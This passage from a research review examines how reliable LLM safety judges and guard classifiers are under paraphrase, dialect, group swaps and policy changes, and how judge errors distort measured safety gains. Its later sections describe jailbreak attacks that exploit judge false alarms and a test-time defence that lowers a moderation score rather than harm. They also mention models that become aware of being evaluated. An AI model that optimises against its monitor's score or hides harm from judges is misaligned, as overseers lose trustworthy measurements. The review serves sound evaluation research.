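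The researchers also had a small language model paraphrase a larger set of responses. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of the responses that a guard had rated clearly safe, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had rated clearly unsafe, depending on the guard.

The second range is less reliable than it looks. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that very few responses were in the clearly unsafe group. The rates also depend on the number of paraphrases, because a response counts if even one paraphrase changes its verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, about 65% of responses would have at least one change with ten paraphrases.

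Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. One pair matches a sentence about people having to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard 3 gave the first an unsafe probability of 0.50 and the second 0.98. Some of that increase is probably right, because the second sentence is a familiar xenophobic taunt. The small model that wrote the paraphrases also filtered them. On a benchmark with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted at its ordinary setting were close equivalents.

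The team then trained the guards to score all the versions of a response alike. For n versions with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training penalty is

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − target|

Using the average score as the target made verdicts very stable, but partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The team's preferred target leans towards the less safe paraphrases when a few look much safer than the rest. With this target, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six guards. The rate of changed verdicts, averaged equally over the clearly safe, ambiguous and clearly unsafe groups, fell by 45% to 81%.

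Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma's average rate fell from 35% to 7%, but its accuracy on a separate benchmark was only 49%. The gains also carried over unevenly to styles outside the training set, such as legalese and mock Shakespeare. All six guards changed their verdicts less often on clearly unsafe responses, but three of them changed their verdicts more often on clearly safe ones.

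### Dialect

Earlier research reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues found that classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The human labels were part of the problem, because annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. But different people's tweets also differ in content, so dialect may not explain the whole gap in how often classifiers labelled them offensive.

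In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects, to change the style but not the content, and ran three text filters on the results. One of these, the open-source filter NSFW-T, scored a description of a laptop on an unmade bed at 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

NSFW-T flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more harmful prompts in Jamaican English, catching 25% of them compared with 30% in standard English. The share of harmless prompts it flagged hardly changed.

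A filter might react to any unusual text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a model that represents texts as points in space. The typos barely affected NSFW-T's false alarms, so the filter was responding to something about the dialects. For OpenAI's tool, typos alone accounted for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point drop in Jamaican English.

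A separate cut-off for each dialect might also fix some of NSFW-T's errors. In African American English, the odds of a flag rose by a factor of 2.9 for harmful prompts and 2.6 for harmless ones, roughly what a uniform shift in log-odds would produce. In Chicano English, they rose by a factor of 1.3 for harmful prompts and 4.2 for harmless ones, so the filter became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which no cut-off can fix.

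No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so they may exaggerate some features of each dialect. Translating them back into standard English suggested that the rewriting had preserved their meaning.

Comparing accuracy across dialects can miss shifts of this kind. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) reports that three small models rating toxicity from 1 to 5 were 92% to 98% consistent between standard languages and their dialects. This consistency measure is based on the gap in accuracy, and the models matched human ratings only about half the time. A judge that rated half the texts too low in the standard language and half too high in the dialect would count as perfectly consistent.

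### Swapping the group

The same approach can be used to vary the people a text is about. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detection. Each template has one version for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models labelled every version as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

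All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%. To compare groups, the researchers calculated an excess error for each one. For each template, they took the model's error on that group's version (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtracted its average error on the other six versions. If a model misses only the version about women, the excess for women is 1. If it also misses one other version, the excess for women is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

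Averaged over the hateful templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, it was too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare how much hate different groups receive would undercount hate against women.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as targeting them as a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women and got other versions right. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict, and the researchers sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases. Still, someone reviewing flagged posts would see these reasons and might act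 on them.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech didn't clearly help. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, and Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, though the definition doesn't mention immigration status.

Comparing groups on identical templates can also shrink an apparent bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the gap was only 3.6 points. Much of the original gap came from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

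### When a swap changes the harm

These tests assume that the change doesn't affect how harmful the text is, but sometimes it does. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "black power" and "white power". Changing one word turns the slogan of a civil-rights movement into a racist one, so a judge should score "white power" higher.

Grammar can also make a swap uneven. In "I really am just going to murder that woman", "woman" may simply be the ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. DeepSeek's verdict that the first sentence isn't hate speech is therefore more defensible than it looks, though the sentence is a threat either way. This defense doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

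Changing only the group a sentence targets can change how much harm it does. "They should all be sent home" is more threatening to refugees, who may face deportation to a war zone, than to retired expatriates. As with translations, whether a judge should give both versions the same score depends on whether the score measures rule-breaking or harm to the people targeted. If it measures harm, people would have to rate each version to establish how large the difference in scores should be.

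This doesn't justify the verdicts on women, because the models were asked for a category, not an amount of harm. The reason they usually gave was that women weren't the target, not that hatred of women does less damage.

The same words can also be more harmful in one context than in another. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise present. A judge that sees only the message must give it the same score in both cases, so the score will be wrong in at least one.

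### Random variation and consistent bias

A judge's verdict can change even when nothing has been reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of rewording judges' instructions, found that 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts changed on a simple rerun, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Researchers need to know this rate before attributing a changed verdict to a paraphrase.

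Averaging reduces random variation in votes but not a consistent bias. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs, 5.7% of its votes changed, but win rates moved by only 0.5 points because the changes mostly cancelled out. The apology moved win rates by 15 points because it shifted votes in one direction.

Suppose two chatbots are equally harmful, but one writes stories and the other writes lists. Chance differences in wording shift each response's score with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the story style lowers every score by 0.10. With 100 responses from each chatbot, the difference between their average scores will be about 0.10, give or take 0.03. With 10,000 responses each, it will be 0.10, give or take 0.003. The extra data make the wrong conclusion, that the storytelling chatbot is less harmful, look more certain. The same bias would make a safety fix that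 only taught a chatbot to apologise look effective.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, suggest averaging a text's score over several altered versions. This removes the effects of chance wording, but it removes a style bias only if the versions differ in style. If a response is written as a story and the altered versions are stories too, their scores would all share the same bias. Rewriting both chatbots' responses in one plain style would make the comparison fairer, but the rewriting might remove harmful details.

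Combining judges reduces bias if their biases point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges partly for this reason, and it was less sensitive to style than most single judges. It still favoured apologies somewhat, as expected, since nearly all the available judges do.

### What a change of verdict leaves unknown

Most of these studies report verdicts, which give little information about the underlying scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the verdict, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. In log-odds, these falls are 0.08 and 4.4. A judge's average score, which a benchmark might report, could therefore drop sharply without any verdict changing.

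For the same reason, we don't know how far the HarmBench classifier's scores shifted to produce the extra misses. If its log-odds for harmful texts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a uniform drop of about 0.8 would raise the miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36. If the standard deviation were 5, the drop would have to be about 4.

Small shifts in score can also change many verdicts. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced a pronoun in online comments with the names of various controversial people and scored the results with a toxicity model. Each name moved the average score by a few hundredths at most. Yet among comments the model flagged before or after the swap, roughly 10% to 40% were flagged in only one of the two versions, depending on the cut-off.

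Sorting texts by confidence before counting changed verdicts can also mislead. In *Guarding the Meaning*, temperature scaling cut the share of ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses whose verdicts changed with style from 50% to 3%. The share fell because the scaling moved other responses into the ambiguous group, although it altered no verdicts.

A study of scores should instead report the change for each matched pair of texts, preferably in log-odds. Three summaries used by Prabhakaran and colleagues cover most of what a reader needs. The average change, with its sign, measures consistent bias, but it isn't enough alone because shifts of +2 and −2 cancel out. The standard deviation across versions of the same text measures how much the score varies, and the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

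Researchers should report these figures separately for harmful and harmless texts, along with the variation from simple reruns. They should also compare the style shift with the effect of a real difference in harm. A style shift of 0.5 in log-odds is small by comparison if one step up in human-rated severity raises the log-odds by 3, but if a step raises them by only 0.6, the shift is nearly as large as the difference the score is supposed to measure.

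## Do scores respond when the harm or the policy changes?

A valid score has to change when the harm changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Researchers need to test both on the same judge, because a judge can pass one test and completely fail the other. For example, a judge that answered "safe" to every text would be unaffected by wording, but it would also miss every change in harm.

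Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a test of this kind from pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. They measure two rates:

- Invariance (S) is how often the judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the right verdict unchanged.
- Sensitivity (R) is how often the judge changes its verdict after an edit that changes the right verdict.

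The judge that always says "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A judge that changes its verdict 30% of the time, whatever the edit, has S = 0.7 and R = 0.3. S + R = 1 for all three. Only a sum above 1 means that the judge changes its verdict more often when it should than when it shouldn't.

The judges had to decide whether each scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, and deleting "may" makes it more definite, so either edit should change the verdict. The control edits changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the level of formality.

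One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then decided whether either sentence in a pair claimed too much, without knowing which one was edited. The human step mattered because an earlier version of the test counted an edit only if the checking model agreed that it widened the claim, and that model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more definite. That test would have left out the changes that models tend to miss.

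The seven judges averaged 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R. Chen and colleagues asked the judges for grades and set the cut-offs themselves. They kept S at 0.90 or above for every judge because a judge can usually gain sensitivity by giving up invariance.

| Judge | Invariance (S) | Sensitivity (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
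| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

The two most invariant judges were also the least sensitive. Claude Haiku, the most sensitive, gave the same grade on a rerun only 41% of the time, so someone choosing a judge for consistency might have rejected it first. All seven judges detected when a claim had been made broader more often than when it had been made more definite (0.383 against 0.262 on average). They were worst at detecting the deletion of a hedge such as "may".

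Chen and colleagues also prove that S places no limit on R. A judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a control edit and change it with probability r after a meaningful one. Because these are different edits, s and r can take any combination of values between 0 and 1. Making a judge more reliable therefore need not make it more valid. But the proof shows only what is possible. In practice, taking a majority vote over several runs might raise R if random variation was hiding a real response. The team plans to test voting and groups of judges but has not yet done so.

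None of these sentences concerns safety, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" might still detect a working bomb recipe. The test is most relevant to misinformation, where changing "this may help some patients" to "this helps patients" can do real damage. A safety version could check that the score rises when an edit adds a name and a time to a vague threat, but not when an edit only reorders the threat's clauses.

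### Rewording the policy

A safety judge's verdict also depends on its policy, so the same double test applies to changes in the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* sets out three principles. Verdicts should stay the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They should move from "unsafe" to "safe" when the policy becomes more lenient. Any remaining instability should occur mainly in cases that people also find ambiguous.

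The main judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They assessed records of AI agents' actions, up to 300 from the ASSEBench benchmark and 200 from R-Judge. ASSEBench gives each record both a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels agreed in half of the ASSEBench sample, which were the clear cases, and conflicted in the rest. A language model reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, swapping synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original.

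The researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a simple rerun. For GPT-5.4-mini, this removed most of the effect, leaving an average of 1.1%. The other three judges averaged 3.5% to 7.6%. The paper's headline maximum is 9.1%, for DeepSeek when the exceptions moved to the front, but its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini after sentences were restructured. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, changed no more verdicts than it did on reruns. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the main judges' verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe".

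Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The paper concludes that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Its own figures contradict this, since DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts under the lenient policy and 9.1% after the worst rewording. But the direction of the changes is an easy test to pass, because a judge that called everything safe under the lenient policy would also change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe".

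The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts fell on clear cases after a rewording that kept the policy's meaning. If changes were spread evenly, about 30% would fall there, because half of the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. The range also includes changes that a rerun would have produced. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31%, even though rewording had no measurable effect on it. The researchers treat the range as an upper bound because moving an exception may change its emphasis. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range is 15% to 34%.

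A better measure is the excess over reruns on clear cases alone, which was 2.7% to 6.5% for the four main judges. That is small for a filter, but it could decide a close comparison between two chatbots if someone reworded the policy between the two tests. A judge that is stable under one policy may also not be stable under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four main judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second.

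### Asking for a different boundary

Making a policy stricter or more lenient, as FlexBench's three strictness levels do, mostly moves a cut-off, but some users need a policy that treats particular subjects differently. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, three of them trained specifically for safety. The main data were 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 194 prompts in English, and 1,000 chatbot responses from a public benchmark.

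They first tested whether judges use new information about a text. The English prompts contained slang or events from after July 2024, and the judges saw each prompt with and without an explanation of the unfamiliar term. The explanations raised average F1 by 0.06. They made no consistent difference for prompts in other languages, probably because most judges could already interpret the local terms. Irrelevant explanations barely hurt performance. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rare words, which fits the idea that they use context mainly where training left them uncertain.

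Changing the policy had much less effect than it should have. One variant classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual prompts, these variants should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy barely affected accuracy measured against the original policy. That alone doesn't prove that judges ignore policies, since the original policy resembled the standards most developers train on. The variants are stronger evidence because they conflict with those standards.

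Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with ordinary ideas of safety. Under a policy that banned only ball sports, they were over 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless subjects, though Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's safety guard did much worse. All the multilingual prompts should have counted as safe under the same policy, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

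Alloula and colleagues then asked for "category 1" or "category 2" in place of "unsafe" or "safe". This more than doubled the judges' response to the policy variants. But a changed verdict is not always a correct one, as their balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts shows:

| Policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "Category 1" or "category 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
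| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Neutral labels removed the loss under the first variant but hardly helped under the second. When the judges assessed responses along with the prompts, neutral labels reduced accuracy under the second variant from 68.4% to 49.4%. The neutral instructions also spelled out a rule for each subject, while the original ones used the terms "high severity" and "low severity". Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions.

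These results are compatible with the large response to lenient policies. A judge can become more lenient by lowering all its log-odds by about the same amount. To treat self-harm as safe and sexual content as unsafe, it has to raise some scores and lower others. The uniform change may be much easier for judges.

### Is a fixed boundary inevitable?

General-purpose models can moderate better when given a detailed policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules to the short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard reached an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and the full policy didn't close the gap. Small differences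 in F1 mean little here because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, but the gap between these two models is large.

Judges adapt more easily to a refinement of a familiar standard than to its reversal. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired the same images with policies that allow them and policies that block them. Its paired score, out of 100, gives credit only when a judge's verdict changes correctly with the policy. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. One small general model had an F1 of 61 but a paired score of 2.4, so a judge can score respectably on ordinary accuracy measures even when its verdicts don't follow the policy.

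Song and colleagues also trained a guard on matched policies for the same image. For each pair, one part of the training penalty is

max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

The penalty is zero when the image's score under the blocking policy is higher than its score under the other policy by at least the margin m. A judge that gives the image the same score under both policies always receives the full penalty of m. The larger of the two guards trained this way had a paired score of 72.1. Its accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 70% on new ones. A guard for AI agents in *AdaGuard* (2026), also trained to follow user-defined policies, reached 89% and 72% accuracy on two benchmarks. Rigid boundaries therefore come partly from how developers train guards, though new policies remain harder.

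Judges also have difficulty with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to list every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, got the full list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. A judge can get these results and still be right about most individual rules. The policies average about 20 rules, and if errors are independent, a judge that is right about each rule 97% of the time gets all 20 right only 54% of the time. By the same calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 90% per rule. That may be good enough for a yes-or-no filter, but a harm score that adds up violations would accumulate the errors.

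### What the score measures when the boundary doesn't move

If a judge applies its own boundary regardless of the policy it is given, its score measures how far a text lies beyond that boundary. In the earlier threshold-and-noise model, the user wants the threshold to come from their policy, but such a judge uses the one it learned in training.

When the two policies differ only in strictness, a new cut-off fixes this. But suppose a news site allows graphic war reporting and bans false medical cures. A judge with its own boundary might give a war report log-odds of 2 and a false cure −1. No single cut-off would then block the cure and allow the report. A chatbot that writes war reports would also look worse by mean score than one that recommends false cures, which is the reverse of the site's policy. A separate correction for each subject would help if the judge also labelled the subject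 reliably.

A reasonable argument for a fixed boundary is that someone tracking a chatbot over several years wants a measure that doesn't change, even if its zero point is somewhat arbitrary. If the judge and its instructions stay exactly the same, a change in score has to come from the texts, not from rewording the instructions. The argument is good for widely condemned harms, where the judge's boundary is close to most users' policies.

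Measuring a chatbot's improvement depends on keeping the same version of the judge. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 63% of verdicts about the same agent records, so replacing a retired judge could change the results more than any improvement in the chatbot. Even a consistent judge may not measure the right thing. If the chatbot on the news site stopped recommending false cures that already scored near zero, its mean score would hardly move.

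The texts also change over time. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a way to adapt judges to new policies, points out that safety norms learned in training stay fixed afterwards. A judge's vocabulary also stays fixed, so as people adopt slang that the judge doesn't recognise, more of the harmful messages will get low scores, and the average may fall while harm stays the same. Rescoring a fixed set of old texts would reveal a change in the judge but not this problem. Detecting it requires new texts from each period, labelled by people who know the current slang and apply the user's own policy.

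## Can scores show that an intervention made a model safer?

Developers often try to make chatbots safer, for example by training them on new examples, changing their internal activations while they write, or adding a defence against misuse. To test such an intervention, they usually send the same harmful requests to the old and new versions and compare how many responses a safety judge flags. If the flagged share falls, the new version may be doing less harm, or the judge may be making different mistakes about its responses.

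The flagged share, q, is

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

- π is the true share of harmful responses.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes.

Suppose 40% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the responses. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot, which changes only its writing style. The true share of harmful responses is still 40%, but the judge now catches only 66% of them, so the flagged share falls to 0.66 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.324. The developer would see an improvement of almost 10 points even though the chatbot is no safer. A drop in sensitivity this large is realistic, since one judge's miss rate rose by 0.24 when Eiras and colleagues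 had responses rewritten as stories.

If the judge's error rates stay the same, the comparison at least points in the right direction, because

change in q = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in π

If a judge correctly classifies 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones, both before and after an intervention, a 10-point fall in the rate of harmful responses appears as only an 8-point fall in the rate of flags. But if the judge's error rates change between the two measurements, flags can fall even when harm has not.

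Mean scores have the same weakness. If harmful responses average 0.85 and harmless ones average 0.10, a chatbot that responds harmfully 40% of the time has a mean score of 0.40. If the average for harmful responses drops to 0.65, the mean drops to 0.32. The lower mean is correct if the harmful responses became less severe and the score follows severity, but it is an error if only their style changed, and the mean alone can't show which happened.

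### Correcting with the wrong error rates

Solving the formula for π gives a correction:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges because the raw share of flagged responses overstates low rates of harm and understates high ones. In the example, a chatbot with 5% harmful responses would have 14% flagged, and about two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms.

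The correction recovers the true share for the original chatbot, (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.40. If the developer uses the same error rates for the fine-tuned version, the result is (0.324 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.28, a false gain of 12 points, which is larger than with no correction. Using the new sensitivity of 0.66 gives 0.224/0.56 = 0.40, the true share.

The correction enlarges the error because it divides by Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless texts equally often. With a J of 0.3, the same loss of sensitivity would produce a false gain of 32 points. With a J of 0, the formula is undefined, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the judge to beat random guessing.

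Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of texts changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this assumes the judge's verdict depends only on the truth about a response and not on which model wrote it. This assumption is Meredith's condition of measurement invariance, applied to yes-or-no verdicts. An intervention that changes a chatbot's style can easily violate it.

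Fiedler demonstrated the problem using judges that marked two chatbots' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both chatbots reversed their ranking, and the confidence interval made the wrong ranking look certain. In mathematics, the chatbots' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a difference of 4.6 points in the other direction. Marking exam answers is a different task from judging harm, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

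### When a judge chooses which texts people label

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to test how well judges handle unusual responses. The researchers collected responses to 100 HarmBench requests from four open chatbots: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma and Qwen3 32B. Some responses answered the plain request, and others came from four kinds of attack, which change what the chatbots write. People rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

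They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama's responses to 58% on the larger Gemma's. Liu and colleagues found that judges' calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its cut-off would not have helped much. Individual judges' scores had no consistent relationship with the five-point ratings, and averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear one. The paper concludes that judges in this setting do only slightly better than chance.

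The paper's description of its own data contains two errors. It gives the total as 6,642 labels in the abstract but 6,442 in the list of contributions. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid labellers did 4,272, so 6,642 is correct. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages must be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the total and the harmful responses can't be the majority. Harmful responses are those rated 3 to 5, and according to the paper, each rating from 1 to 5 has fewer responses than the one before, so ratings 3 to 5 can't make up more than 60% of the data.

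People labeled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had scored above 0.5. So about 78% of the flags they checked were false alarms. This is arguably more striking than the headline result, although it depends on how many responses each attack contributed.

The filter made sense because most responses were plain refusals, and labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget without revealing many errors. But it removed nearly all the easy cases, so every other judge looks worse than it would on a chatbot's full output.

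Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful responses and 900 harmless ones, of which 850 are obvious refusals. The first judge flags the 100 harmful responses and the 50 tricky harmless ones, and people label only those 150. A second judge has an AUROC of 0.55 on the labelled responses, close to chance. If it also scores every obvious refusal below every harmful response, its AUROC on all 1,000 is

(850 × 1 + 50 × 0.55) / 900 = 0.975

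A judge can therefore be nearly useless for checking another judge's flags and still separate harmful from harmless responses very well overall. The coin-flip result is good evidence about flagged responses, which attack researchers count as successes, but it doesn't show that judges perform at chance on all chatbot responses.

The filter also weakens the evidence on degrees of harm, because removing the low scores narrows the range, which usually reduces a correlation. The ratings also recorded how fully a chatbot complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work, rather than how severe the harm would be. Complete advice on a petty theft and on a bombing could both get a 5, so the scores of a judge that graded severity perfectly might have correlated poorly with the ratings.

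In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the filter affected another result, their finding that responses did not become more harmful as attacks progressed. Filtering probably removed many refusals from the early stages, so the harm rate was already high at the start.

#### Counting the judge's mistakes as successes

One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the responses are independent, the chance that it flags at least one harmless response within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The attack would then appear to succeed on most requests even if the chatbot never wrote anything harmful.

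To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, this many-attempts attack went from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the flags are independent, one flag gives a 22% chance of a real success, and ten give a 92% chance of at least one. Flags on the same request are probably not independent, so ten would give less assurance than that.

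Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not account for harm the judge missed. In the fine-tuning example, it gives 0.36 before the change and 0.264 after, still a false gain of almost 10 points. Finding the missed harm requires human labels on responses that the judge passed, which this dataset doesn't have.

### Searching for a low score

A defence can exploit a judge's errors in the opposite direction. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that keeps the words of a prompt but adjusts its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the chatbot. The method makes eight small random changes, scores the responses with OpenAI's moderation tool, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the highest category score. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping early if that score drops below 0.1.

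On 2,000 harmful prompts, the number of flagged responses from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 218 to zero, and its mean score fell from 0.106 to 0.012. Four of the five chatbots tested ended up with no flagged responses on any benchmark. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, still had 59 flagged responses on the same prompts, down from 278.

Saglam and Kalogerias measured the outcome with the same moderation score that the search had minimised. Zero flags therefore shows that the search succeeded in lowering that score. Some of the improvement is probably real, since replacing harmful instructions with a refusal is an obvious way to lower the score. But the search would also accept a harmful response that the moderation tool underrated.

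A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a chatbot can write ten equally harmful responses to a prompt. A judge's log-odds for these responses average 1, a probability of 0.73, and vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. A defence that always picks the lowest-scoring response will get average log-odds of about −0.54, a probability of 0.37, without reducing harm. If a second judge's errors are unrelated to the first's, its log-odds for the chosen responses will still average 1, showing no improvement. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about half of the false improvement will remain in the second judge's scores.

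The error-rate formula can't correct this result, because the search continues whenever a harmful response scores high. Any harmful response left at the end is therefore almost certainly one that the judge missed. The judge's sensitivity to the remaining harm is close to zero, so the flagged share will be close to zero whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions. At a sensitivity of around 0.2, a near-zero flagged rate gives almost no information about how many defects there are.

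Saglam and Kalogerias also ran the method on 210 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Because mean scores did not rise, they concluded that the method leaves the substance of already-safe responses intact. A moderation score is poor evidence for that, since a useless answer can score as low as a helpful one. The comparison with other defences is also uneven, because three rival methods had not optimised the score used to rank them. Those methods left 85, 122 and 199 responses flagged on the Llama prompts.

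The search is a form of coaching, in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. Scoring the responses with a second judge, or having people read a sample of them, could show whether the search improved anything besides the score.

### Empty and broken text

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations as it writes, to make some behaviour more or less likely. If the steering is too strong, the model may stop writing sensible text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used steering to change how often models mentioned being under evaluation. At some strengths, Qwen3 32B returned empty responses. The paper marks these cases on its plots and leaves them out of its averages. Its judge rated signs of awareness, not harm, but the same breakdown could easily distort a safety test.

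Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests. After strong steering, it gives 20 harmful answers, 30 harmless ones and 50 blank ones. There are two obvious ways to report this:

| Treatment of blank responses | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
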